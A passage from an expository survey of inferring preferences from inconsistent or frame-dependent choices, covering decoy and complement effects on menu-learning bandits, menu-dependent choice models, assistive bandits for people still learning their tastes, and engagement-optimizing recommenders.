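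Participants selected both items in 16% of pairs. Three of the 141 participants selected everything on every menu, and Gerasimou excluded them because their choices revealed nothing. For the other 138, he calculated Houtman–Maks scores, allowing rankings with ties. For 100 of them (72%), a ranking explained at least 35 of the 50 choices. In this group, 83 had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking, and they averaged more than three ties.

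The limit of 15 is generous, since it allows a person to contradict the ranking almost a third of the time. It is still well below 25, the score of the most consistent of 10,000 simulated random choosers.

Selecting both items can also mean that a person cannot compare them. *Incomparability* differs from indifference in how the items relate to a third one. A person who is indifferent between a £10 book voucher and a £10 café voucher should prefer an £11 book voucher to both. A person who can't compare books with coffee will prefer the £11 book voucher to the £10 one, but may still be unable to compare the £11 voucher with the café voucher. Choices from a single menu aren't enough to distinguish indifference from incomparability, but choices from a set of overlapping menus can be, because indifference has to be transitive.

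Gerasimou fits only rankings in which every two items are comparable. A participant who selected both items because they could not compare them is therefore counted as indifferent or, if their choices don't fit such a ranking, as inconsistent. The 38 participants whose choices fit the rankings poorly may include such people, but a poor fit alone doesn't prove that someone couldn't compare the items.

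### When the presentation changes the choice

The methods described so far need many choices from the same person. Often an observer sees each person choose only once, as when an employee either joins a pension plan or does not. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) deals with this case. A *frame* is a feature of the situation that affects choices but not preferences, such as which option is the default.

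Suppose there are two options, A and B, and chance decides which frame each person sees. When the frame favours A, 80% choose A. When it favours B, 40% do. If nobody moves against the frame, meaning that nobody chooses A only when the frame favours B, there are three groups:

- 40% always choose A, since they do so even when the frame favours B.
- 20% always choose B, since they do so even when the frame favours A.
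- The remaining 40% follow the frame.

Goldin and Reck call people *consistent* if they would choose the same option under both frames, and assume that these people's choices reveal their preferences. Of the 60% who are consistent, two thirds prefer A. The observer can calculate this even if each person chooses only once.

The choices of the other 40% reveal nothing about what they prefer. The share of the population that prefers A could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if they all prefer B, to 80%, if they all prefer A. This assumes that everyone has a preference and that consistent choosers reveal theirs.

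If some people move against the frame, we can infer less from the data. If their share is m, then 40% − m always choose A and 20% − m always choose B, and m could be anything up to 20%. The share of consistent choosers who prefer A is then anywhere from two thirds to 100%, and the population share anywhere from 20% to 100%. Goldin and Reck note that most people may then prefer one option even if most choose the other under every frame. Suppose 20% always choose A, 10% always choose B, 35% follow the frame and 35% move against it. Under either frame, 55% choose A, but if everyone whose choice depends on the frame prefers B, then 80% of the population prefers B.

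#### Narrowing the range

A weaker frame narrows the range because fewer people follow it. Goldin and Reck also suggest two ways to learn about the people who do.

The observer can compare them with consistent choosers who resemble them. Suppose half the population is experienced and half is not:

| Group | Choose A when the frame favours A | Choose A when it favours B | Always A | Always B | Consistent choosers who prefer A |
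|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 75% | 65% | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Inexperienced | 85% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 50% |

Together, the groups produce the original 80% and 40%. If the frame-followers in each group have the same preferences as its consistent choosers, then about 61% of the population prefers A. This is lower than two thirds because inexperienced people, who are less likely to prefer A, are also more likely to follow the frame. The estimate is wrong if frame-followers differ from consistent choosers in a way the observer can't see.

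A *decision quality instrument*, such as the time people have to choose, avoids this problem for some of the frame-followers. It changes how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Suppose that when people get more time, 70% choose A under the frame that favours A and 50% choose it under the other. Then 50% always choose A and 30% always choose B, so the range for the share who prefer A narrows to 50–70%. If extra time only turns frame-followers into consistent choosers, another 10% of the population has revealed a preference for A and another 10% a preference for B. If the remaining 20% are also evenly divided, 60% of the population prefers A.

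In data on a pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that most consistent employees preferred to enrol. But employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to their preference for enrolling, so the consistent employees were not typical of all employees. Goldin and Reck conclude that, under plausible assumptions, most employees prefer to enrol, but those likely to leave the firm within two years are more likely than others to prefer not to.

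### Does each method assume which choices are mistakes?

All these methods face the objection that you can't infer a preference from contradictory choices without first deciding which choices to trust. Houtman and Maks trust the largest consistent part of the data. Liang trusts patterns that recur. Goldin and Reck trust people who choose the same option under both frames, which fails if a bias leads people to the same mistake under both. Nishimura trusts a comparison unless a third item contradicts it. Bernheim and Rangel don't call any choice a mistake, but the adviser still has to decide which choices count and which conditions are ancillary.

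In *Choice and individual welfare*, Chambers and Hayashi (2008) consider a friend who chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, and ask which you should give them as a present. You could argue for y because the friend chose it from more options, or for x because the friend chose it in a direct comparison with y. Chambers and Hayashi argue that any answer requires a value judgement from outside the data.

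They also prove a general version of this. Suppose a rule turns any set of choice frequencies into a complete ranking, and whenever it ranks one item above another in two sets of data, it does the same in any mixture of the two. With some further conditions, the rule must score each item by multiplying how often the person chooses it from each menu by a weight for that choice, then adding the results. The data don't determine the weights. In the four-item example, equal weights give x a score of 5, y and z 3 each, and w 0. If the choice from {x, z} counts four times as much as the others, z scores 6 and comes first.

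The x, y, z part of the example shows how much depends on the explanation. Akgün and Gerasimou fit three well-known models of imperfect choice to these four menus, and each can explain all the choices perfectly:

- *Shortlisting*: the person first eliminates z if y is available, then takes the best remaining item according to the ranking z, x, y.
- *Limited attention*: the person ranks the items x, y, z, but overlooks x on {x, z}.
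- *Overwhelming choice*: the person ranks the items y, z, x, but overlooks y on {x, y} and both y and z on {x, y, z}.

The person's favourite item is z, x or y, depending on the model. Each model also allows several other explanations of the choices, 29 across the three.

An example in Ridout's *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2021) has the same pattern and shows that a ranking can be wrong even if no choice contradicts it. Someone can watch film B alone (x), film A next to a disabled stranger (y), or film A alone (z). They choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, and they choose x when all three are available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks y above z because the person never chooses z when y is available. This ranking suggests that the person prefers sitting with the stranger to sitting alone when the film is the same.

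Ridout draws the opposite conclusion. In her model, the person chooses the option they like best among those they can justify. They would rather sit alone, but when both rooms show the same film they have no excuse to do so, so they join the stranger. When the films differ, they can sit alone and claim to prefer the film in that room. Their actual ranking is z, x, y, which explains all four choices. Ridout adapted the pattern from the most common choices in a 1979 experiment. Each participant chose only once, so the data do not show that any individual follows this pattern.

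#### Answers to the objection

Bernheim and Rangel define what is better for a person by what the person chooses. They treat preferences as a convenient summary of choices, not as something hidden to recover. Bernheim defends this partly by arguing that attempts to measure well-being directly, or to infer it from choices, face serious conceptual difficulties. On this view, Ridout's explanation of the person's motives is irrelevant. But an adviser who picks a seat for this person, with nobody there to judge them, would probably care about the motive. She could treat the need for an excuse as an ancillary condition, but that would rely on a theory of why the person chose as they did.

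Chambers and Hayashi accept the objection and ask for the judgement to be explicit. They call their ranking a "suitable" stand-in for a person's welfare, not the person's true preference. Nishimura's theorem also helps make the judgement explicit, since anyone who rejects the transitive core has to say which of the six requirements they reject. Stating the assumptions makes it easier to see where two advisers disagree, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

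Extra observations can sometimes settle whether an assumption holds. Liang tests one using a range of costs, and Goldin and Reck test one using variation in time pressure. Akgün and Gerasimou test models of choice by checking whether the models also explain random choices. Among the 82 knitters whose choices fitted no ranking, limited attention explained 91% perfectly, but it also explained 37% of simulated random choosers. Shortlisting explained only 5% of the knitters and about 1% of the random choosers. When a model fits random choices as easily as limited attention does, an adviser has little reason to accept the ranking it implies, even if it fits a person's choices perfectly.

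Some researchers suggest using other data in addition to choices. For example, if a record of eye movements showed that the person never looked at x when choosing from {x, z}, an adviser would have a reason to discount that choice and recommend x. The adviser would have a reason to respect the choice if the record instead showed the person comparing x and z at length before taking z.

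## Where the condition fails, and where it holds but misleads

### Items that sell better together

Suppose a shop has four items and displays two at a time. A is a coffee machine and B is a pack of capsules that fits it. Customers accept each of them with probability 0.5 when the two appear together and 0.1 otherwise. C is a lamp and D is an umbrella, and customers accept each of these with probability 0.3 regardless of which item appears with it.

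| Menu | A or B | C or D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.5 each | – | 1.0 |
| {C, D} | – | 0.3 each | 0.6 |
| Any other pair | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The optimal set is {A, B}. The weak condition requires the machine's valuation to be at least as high beside the lamp as beside its capsules, but it falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Averages over random pairs are also misleading. The machine and its capsules appear together on only one of the three menus that include each of them, so each averages (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.233. The lamp and the umbrella each average 0.3. A learner that commits to the two items with the highest averages offers {C, D} and loses 0.4 per round.

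Yang and colleagues' regret bound for upper confidence bounds does not apply here. Their proof needs each optimal-set member's index to stay at or above that member's valuation on the set, which is 0.5 for the machine. Without the weak condition, the index is only sure to stay above the machine's average valuation on the menus where it has appeared, which could be close to 0.1. The algorithm might still find {A, B}, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

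A learner that relies on the condition can derive a false conclusion. Suppose it rules out untested menus by adding up the lowest valuations observed for their items, and it has offered {A, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}. It has observed valuations of 0.1 for the machine (A) and 0.1 for the capsules (B), so it concludes that {A, B} could total at most 0.2 if it were optimal and rules it out, although the true total is 1.0.

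Complements do no harm if they stay outside the optimal set. If the machine and capsules each had a valuation of 0.25 when offered together, instead of 0.5, {C, D} would be the best menu, and the condition would hold because the valuations of the lamp and umbrella never change. In this example, the condition fails once the shared valuation exceeds 0.3, but random averages still favour {C, D} until it reaches 0.7.

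### The attraction effect

Psychologists have found that adding an inferior item, the *decoy*, makes people more likely to choose a similar but better item, the *target*, over a *competitor*. This is called the *attraction effect*. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* traces the original definition to Huber, Payne and Puto, who required the target, but not the competitor, to be better than the decoy. For example, the decoy could be a laptop that costs the same as the target but is slightly slower, while the competitor is slower still but cheaper.

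*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people 6 dollars or a pen. In the group that chose between the money and a nice pen, 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the nice pen, and the share taking the money fell from 64% to 52%. No random utility model can produce this pattern, because in such a model adding an item cannot increase the share of people who choose any of the others. The paper shows that this pattern could arise either because the plain pen counts against the money or because the two pens support each other.

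Researchers dispute how reliable the attraction effect is. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* describes more than 30 years of positive findings in choices between gambles, visual judgements, and the behaviour of slime mould. It also notes that Frederick, Lee and Baskin, among others, have cast doubt on the effect in consumer choice.

Averages can hide large differences between people. In an experiment with 38 participants, reported in *Attraction to similar options*, people chose the target 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven participants differed significantly from 50%, compared with about two expected by chance. Two of those seven chose the target less than half the time.

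Purchase records provide some evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* finds that British wine buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer. The preference was stronger when a wine was better and cheaper than a larger share of the alternatives. Frequent buyers were much less biased. These records are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, since nobody assigned the menus at random. The evidence as a whole suggests that the effect exists but is often small and differs between people, so a learner can't assume that it is either present or absent.

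#### When a decoy breaks the condition

The boost to the target breaks the weak condition only if the decoy belongs to the optimal set, because the target then does worse on menus without the decoy. If the decoy is outside the optimal set, the target does better on a suboptimal menu than on the optimal set, which the condition allows. But a decoy also takes customers from the competitor, and this can break the condition even when the decoy is outside the optimal set.

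Suppose a shop displays three of four items: a target T, a competitor C, a decoy D and another item X. On {T, C, D}, T has a valuation of 0.46, C has 0.32 and D has 0.02, for a total of 0.80. On {T, C, X}, the valuations depend on what kind of item X is:

| Item X | T | C | X | Total | Best menu | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracts few people | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.75 | {T, C, D} | Fails: T falls from 0.46 to 0.36 without D |
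| Attracts some of C's customers | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.84 | {T, C, X} | Holds |
| Attracts people who would otherwise take nothing | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.84 | {T, C, X} | Fails: C falls from 0.34 to 0.32 when D replaces X |

The other two menus cause no violation if T has 0.50, X has 0.20 and D has 0.02 on the menu without C, and C has 0.40, X has 0.20 and D has 0.10 on the menu without T.

Decoys should rarely belong to the optimal set if the learner counts acceptances. Almost nobody takes the decoy, so it belongs in the set only if it brings the target more new customers than another item would attract in the same slot. The decoy could not have done this in the pen experiment, because everyone took something.

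A decoy is more likely to belong to the best menu if the seller makes more money on the target. The condition holds in the second row of the table, but suppose that T brings in 2 dollars and every other item 1 dollar. The seller then earns 1.26 dollars per customer from {T, C, D} and 1.20 from {T, C, X}. The best menu now includes the decoy, so the condition fails, although customers behave as before.

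*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two related effects that can be analysed the same way. In the compromise effect, an extreme option makes a middling one more attractive, and in the similarity effect, similar items take customers from each other. An extreme option that some people buy is more likely than a decoy to belong to the optimal set, so the compromise effect may be the greater threat to the condition. The similarity effect caused the violation in the earlier example of two running shoes and a pair of boots.

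### Testing the condition

The weak condition refers to the optimal set, so a learner can test it only after settling on a menu, and even then only partially. The learner offers that menu's items in other combinations and compares their valuations there with those on the presumed optimal set. A clear drop means that either the condition is false or the presumed set isn't optimal, and either is a reason to keep searching.

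With six items and menus of three, a full check involves 18 menus and 27 comparisons. Detecting a drop from 0.30 to 0.25 takes about 300 offers of each menu, if the difference has to reach two standard errors and the learner already knows the first number precisely. That adds up to about 5,400 rounds, many of them on poor menus. The learner also has to allow for false alarms. If no valuation ever changed and each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a drop by accident, one or two of the 27 would show one. With 20 items and menus of ten, there are 184,754 menus, so the learner can only check a sample.

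Even a full check can miss the best menu. Suppose the learner in the coffee machine example has settled on {C, D}. It then offers every other menu that contains the lamp or the umbrella, and these two items each have a valuation of exactly 0.3 every time, so the condition appears to hold. The check never includes {A, B}, which contains neither item. If the machine and capsules also had valuations of 0.1 together, {C, D} would be optimal and the condition would be true. The learner can distinguish the two cases only by offering {A, B}.

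The learner could add random menus to the check. This works if menus better than the presumed optimum are common. If 1% of all menus were better, 300 random menus would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if only one of the 184,756 menus were better, 1,000 random menus would include it only about 0.5% of the time.

Knowing the items helps more here than random sampling. A shopkeeper who knows that the capsules fit the machine would try the two together first. The check also can't rule out later changes, such as a new fashion that makes two items complements after the learner has stopped testing.

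### Models that learn menu effects

A learner can try to predict how each menu changes people's choices, rather than assume a condition. Estimating each menu's effect separately would take far too much data, so models that do this assume the effects follow some pattern.

Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, give each item several scores and let the menu determine how much each score counts:

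$$g(x, s) = \sum_{i} w_i(s)\, f_i(x).$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is item x's score on the i-th scale, $w_i(s)$ is the weight of that scale on menu s, and the model predicts that people choose the item with the highest weighted total. Suppose laptop A scores 8 for quality and 3 for price, while laptop B scores 5 and 7. With weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on price, A's total is 6.0 and B's is 5.8, so the model predicts A. If adding a third laptop draws attention to price and the weights become equal, A's total falls to 5.5 and B's rises to 6.0, so the model predicts B over A. With fixed weights, adding the third laptop could not reverse their order. The full model also measures each item's scores against a reference point that depends on the menu, and treats losses differently from gains.

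Rosenfeld and his co-authors prove that with enough scales, such a model can represent any pattern of choice, including reversals and cycles. But this flexibility requires more data. Their bound on the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks only with the square root of the number of observed choices, so halving the bound takes four times as many choices. The bound is also larger when the weights react more strongly to the menu.

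They tested the model on records of people choosing flights, hotels and news articles. The table shows how often each method's first guess was right, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points:

| Data | Multinomial logit | Best method with fixed scores | Menu-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 38.4% | 40.3% | 45.4% |
| Hotels | 30.1% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| News | 37.7% | 37.7% | 38.0% |

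The menu-dependent model is clearly better for flights. For hotels and news, its lead over the best fixed-score method is about the size of the standard error, so modeling menu effects would have gained the platform little there.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two other ways to simplify menu effects. In the first, *First Evaluate Then Aggregate*, a neural network scores an item paired with each of the other items on the menu, then combines the scores. In the second, *First Aggregate Then Evaluate*, the network summarizes the whole menu, then scores each item using that summary.

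Describing pairwise effects takes far fewer numbers than listing every valuation. With 20 items and menus of ten, there are about 1.85 million valuations but only 380 pairwise effects. Adding up these effects would reproduce the Digital Camera's valuations exactly, since each rival reduces them by a fixed amount. This method would fail for an item that sells only when two particular others are both on display.

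*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) models a person as having several hidden utilities, such as one for a laptop's speed and one for its weight. The person may keep more than one item, and rejects an item only if another on the menu is better on every utility. The method estimates both the utilities and how many there are. It can handle people who can't compare two laptops, but it still implies alpha, because an unbeaten item stays unbeaten when other items are removed from the menu. The model therefore can't fit a person who keeps the target only when the decoy is present.

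All these methods predict choices for menus someone else has selected. A learner still has to search for the best menu, and the predictions are reliable only for menus similar to those in its data.

Brandt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) show in *Finding Optimal Arms in Non-stochastic Combinatorial Bandits with Semi-bandit Feedback* how many offers a learner may need to find the item with the highest average valuation over all menus of size k. In the worst case, the number of offers grows in proportion to the number of menus that contain a given item, which is 92,378 for 20 items and menus of ten, because an unusual valuation on a skipped menu could change the answer. If one item is best on every menu, the number of offers can instead grow in proportion to n/k, the number of items divided by the menu size, which is 2 in this example. These figures leave out constant factors and the repeated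 offers needed to average out noise.

### When people don't yet know what they like

A learner can choose the wrong menu even when the weak condition holds exactly, because the optimal set is only the menu from which people accept items most often. Suppose a listener accepts familiar albums 60% of the time and unfamiliar ones 20% of the time, whatever else is on offer. The condition holds, the regret guarantee applies, and the learner soon stops offering unfamiliar albums. If the listener would have come to love one of those albums, they won't discover this, and it won't appear in the learner's data.

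Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an assistant that helps a person who is still learning. There are no menus. In each round:

1. The person suggests an item, based on how earlier items turned out.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and decides which item the person actually gets.
3. The person experiences the item and learns how good it was. The assistant doesn't.

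Each item has a fixed average reward $\mu_i$, which neither of them knows at first. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best item every time.

The task is easy if the person already knows what they like and only slips occasionally. The assistant can pick whichever item the person has suggested most often. If the person suggests the best item with probability $f^*$ and item i with a lower probability $f_i$, independently in each round, the total regret never exceeds

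$$\sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\big(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i}\big)^2},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best item's average reward and the sum covers all other items. With two items and a person who suggests the better one 60% of the time, this is about 50 times the difference in reward, however long the two continue.

The same assistant can fail permanently with a person who is learning. Suppose someone knows that their usual café is good half the time. A new café is good 80% of the time, but their first visit is bad. If they always choose the café with the best record so far, they go back to the usual one. If the assistant also picks the usual café in that round, both will pick it forever, because the person gets no new evidence about the new one. The person's choices become perfectly consistent, but they result from one unlucky visit. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability,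 so the average loss per round does not go to zero.

A better assistant makes sure that the person keeps trying every item. It chooses each item at fixed times, which become rarer but never stop, and otherwise chooses the item the person has suggested most often. The person's average for each item then approaches its true value. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss goes to zero as long as the person suggests the item with the best record more often than any other.

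#### Good learners can be hard to help

The people who learn best alone don't always do best with an assistant. For example, a person following the *win-stay, lose-shift* rule suggests the same item again after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. They do badly alone because they keep leaving the best item. But each suggestion shows the assistant whether the last result was good, so the assistant effectively sees every reward and can use the best possible bandit algorithm.

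Chan and colleagues also prove that for any assistant to pick a wrong item with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N items is best. With 16 items and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. Someone whose suggestions are mostly random may not provide that much, however good their judgement is.

In simulations with four items and 50 rounds, Chan and his co-authors trained an assistant for each of several kinds of person. Each good result counts as 1. The table shows how much total reward changed compared with having no assistant:

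| How the person chooses | Assistant knows how the person learns | Assistant assumes the person knows what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each item as often as it is likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper confidence bounds with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal without help) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

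Assuming that the person already knew what they liked made the assistant worse than having no assistant in every case but one. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The safest assistant was the one trained for people who usually choose whatever has the best record but sometimes choose at random, since it helped all of the first four groups.

In another version, the assistant either picks an item itself or lets the person pick. Trained assistants first chose items evenly so that the person could learn about all of them, then watched what the person picked, and finally chose the apparent favourite. A recommender could similarly treat acceptances as evidence of taste only after people have tried a range of items.

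These results come from simple rules, not real people, and each item's average reward stays fixed, so a song that becomes dull after many plays doesn't fit the model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but assumes the person always knows their current preferences. It gives efficient algorithms for the person and the assistant that together earn, in the long run, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. This guarantee assumes that the changes don't depend on what the person and the assistant do, so it doesn't cover someone whose tastes develop in response to the assistant's choices.

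### When clicks don't reflect what people want

Some people know what they want but behave in a way that hides it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user as a deliberate "system 2" that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive "system 1" that decides for how long. The algorithm optimizes for the time users spend.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The algorithm favours the singer because those songs keep the user listening longer, and other users do want to hear them. The user can object only by skipping the songs. The model assumes that users know how much they value each kind of music and commit to a rule for skipping. The algorithm has access to these rules, infers each user's type from their behaviour,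 and responds in the way that maximizes listening time.

If enough users want calm music, their readiness to skip the singer is enough to make the algorithm start with calm music. Otherwise, the user has to give up some enjoyment first. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to the user and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, and that the user values each later song at γ times the one before. Listening to the singer throughout is worth 8/(1 − γ). Skipping one song and hearing calm music from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), which is more only if γ is above 0.8. In general, Shirali finds that the user skips only if

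$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a},$$

where $r_b$ is the value of the item the user really wants and $r_a$ that of the tempting one. The left side is the user's *effective horizon*, roughly the number of songs the user looks ahead. It has to exceed 5 in the example. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, it would have to exceed 20. So the user needs the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the right one, although the loss per song is then small. A user with a shorter horizon listens to the singer, and the algorithm never learns that they wanted something else.

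A button for expressing dislike makes this easier. Suppose pressing it is a slight nuisance that reduces the user's enjoyment by 1, and the singer keeps them listening twice as long as calm music does. The user can play the singer's songs a little less than half the time and press the button whenever one comes up. The required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5, because the user no longer has to give up all the enjoyment of a song to show that they want something else.

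This result is theoretical, and Shirali acknowledges that real users may not know what each item is worth to them and that real algorithms don't have access to users' strategies. The model also leaves out content creators, who might produce more of whatever the algorithm favours.

A menu learner that counts minutes has the same problem. Suppose the listener plays each of the singer's albums for 40 minutes and each calm album for 20, whatever else is on the menu. The weak condition holds, and the optimal set fills with the singer's albums. If the listener starts to refuse them more than half the time, they average less than 20 minutes, and the calm albums become optimal. Yang and colleagues' algorithm would eventually adjust, but their guarantee assumes fixed valuations, so it doesn't bound how long the adjustment would take.

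The platform could instead measure something closer to what people want, such as whether they are still glad they got a recommendation a week later. Shirali mentions long-term benefit as an alternative goal, but notes that the platform often has to infer it from behaviour. The weak condition would also need a new justification for this measure. Two albums that compete for a listener's minutes might make each other more rewarding, for instance if one introduces the listener to the other's style.
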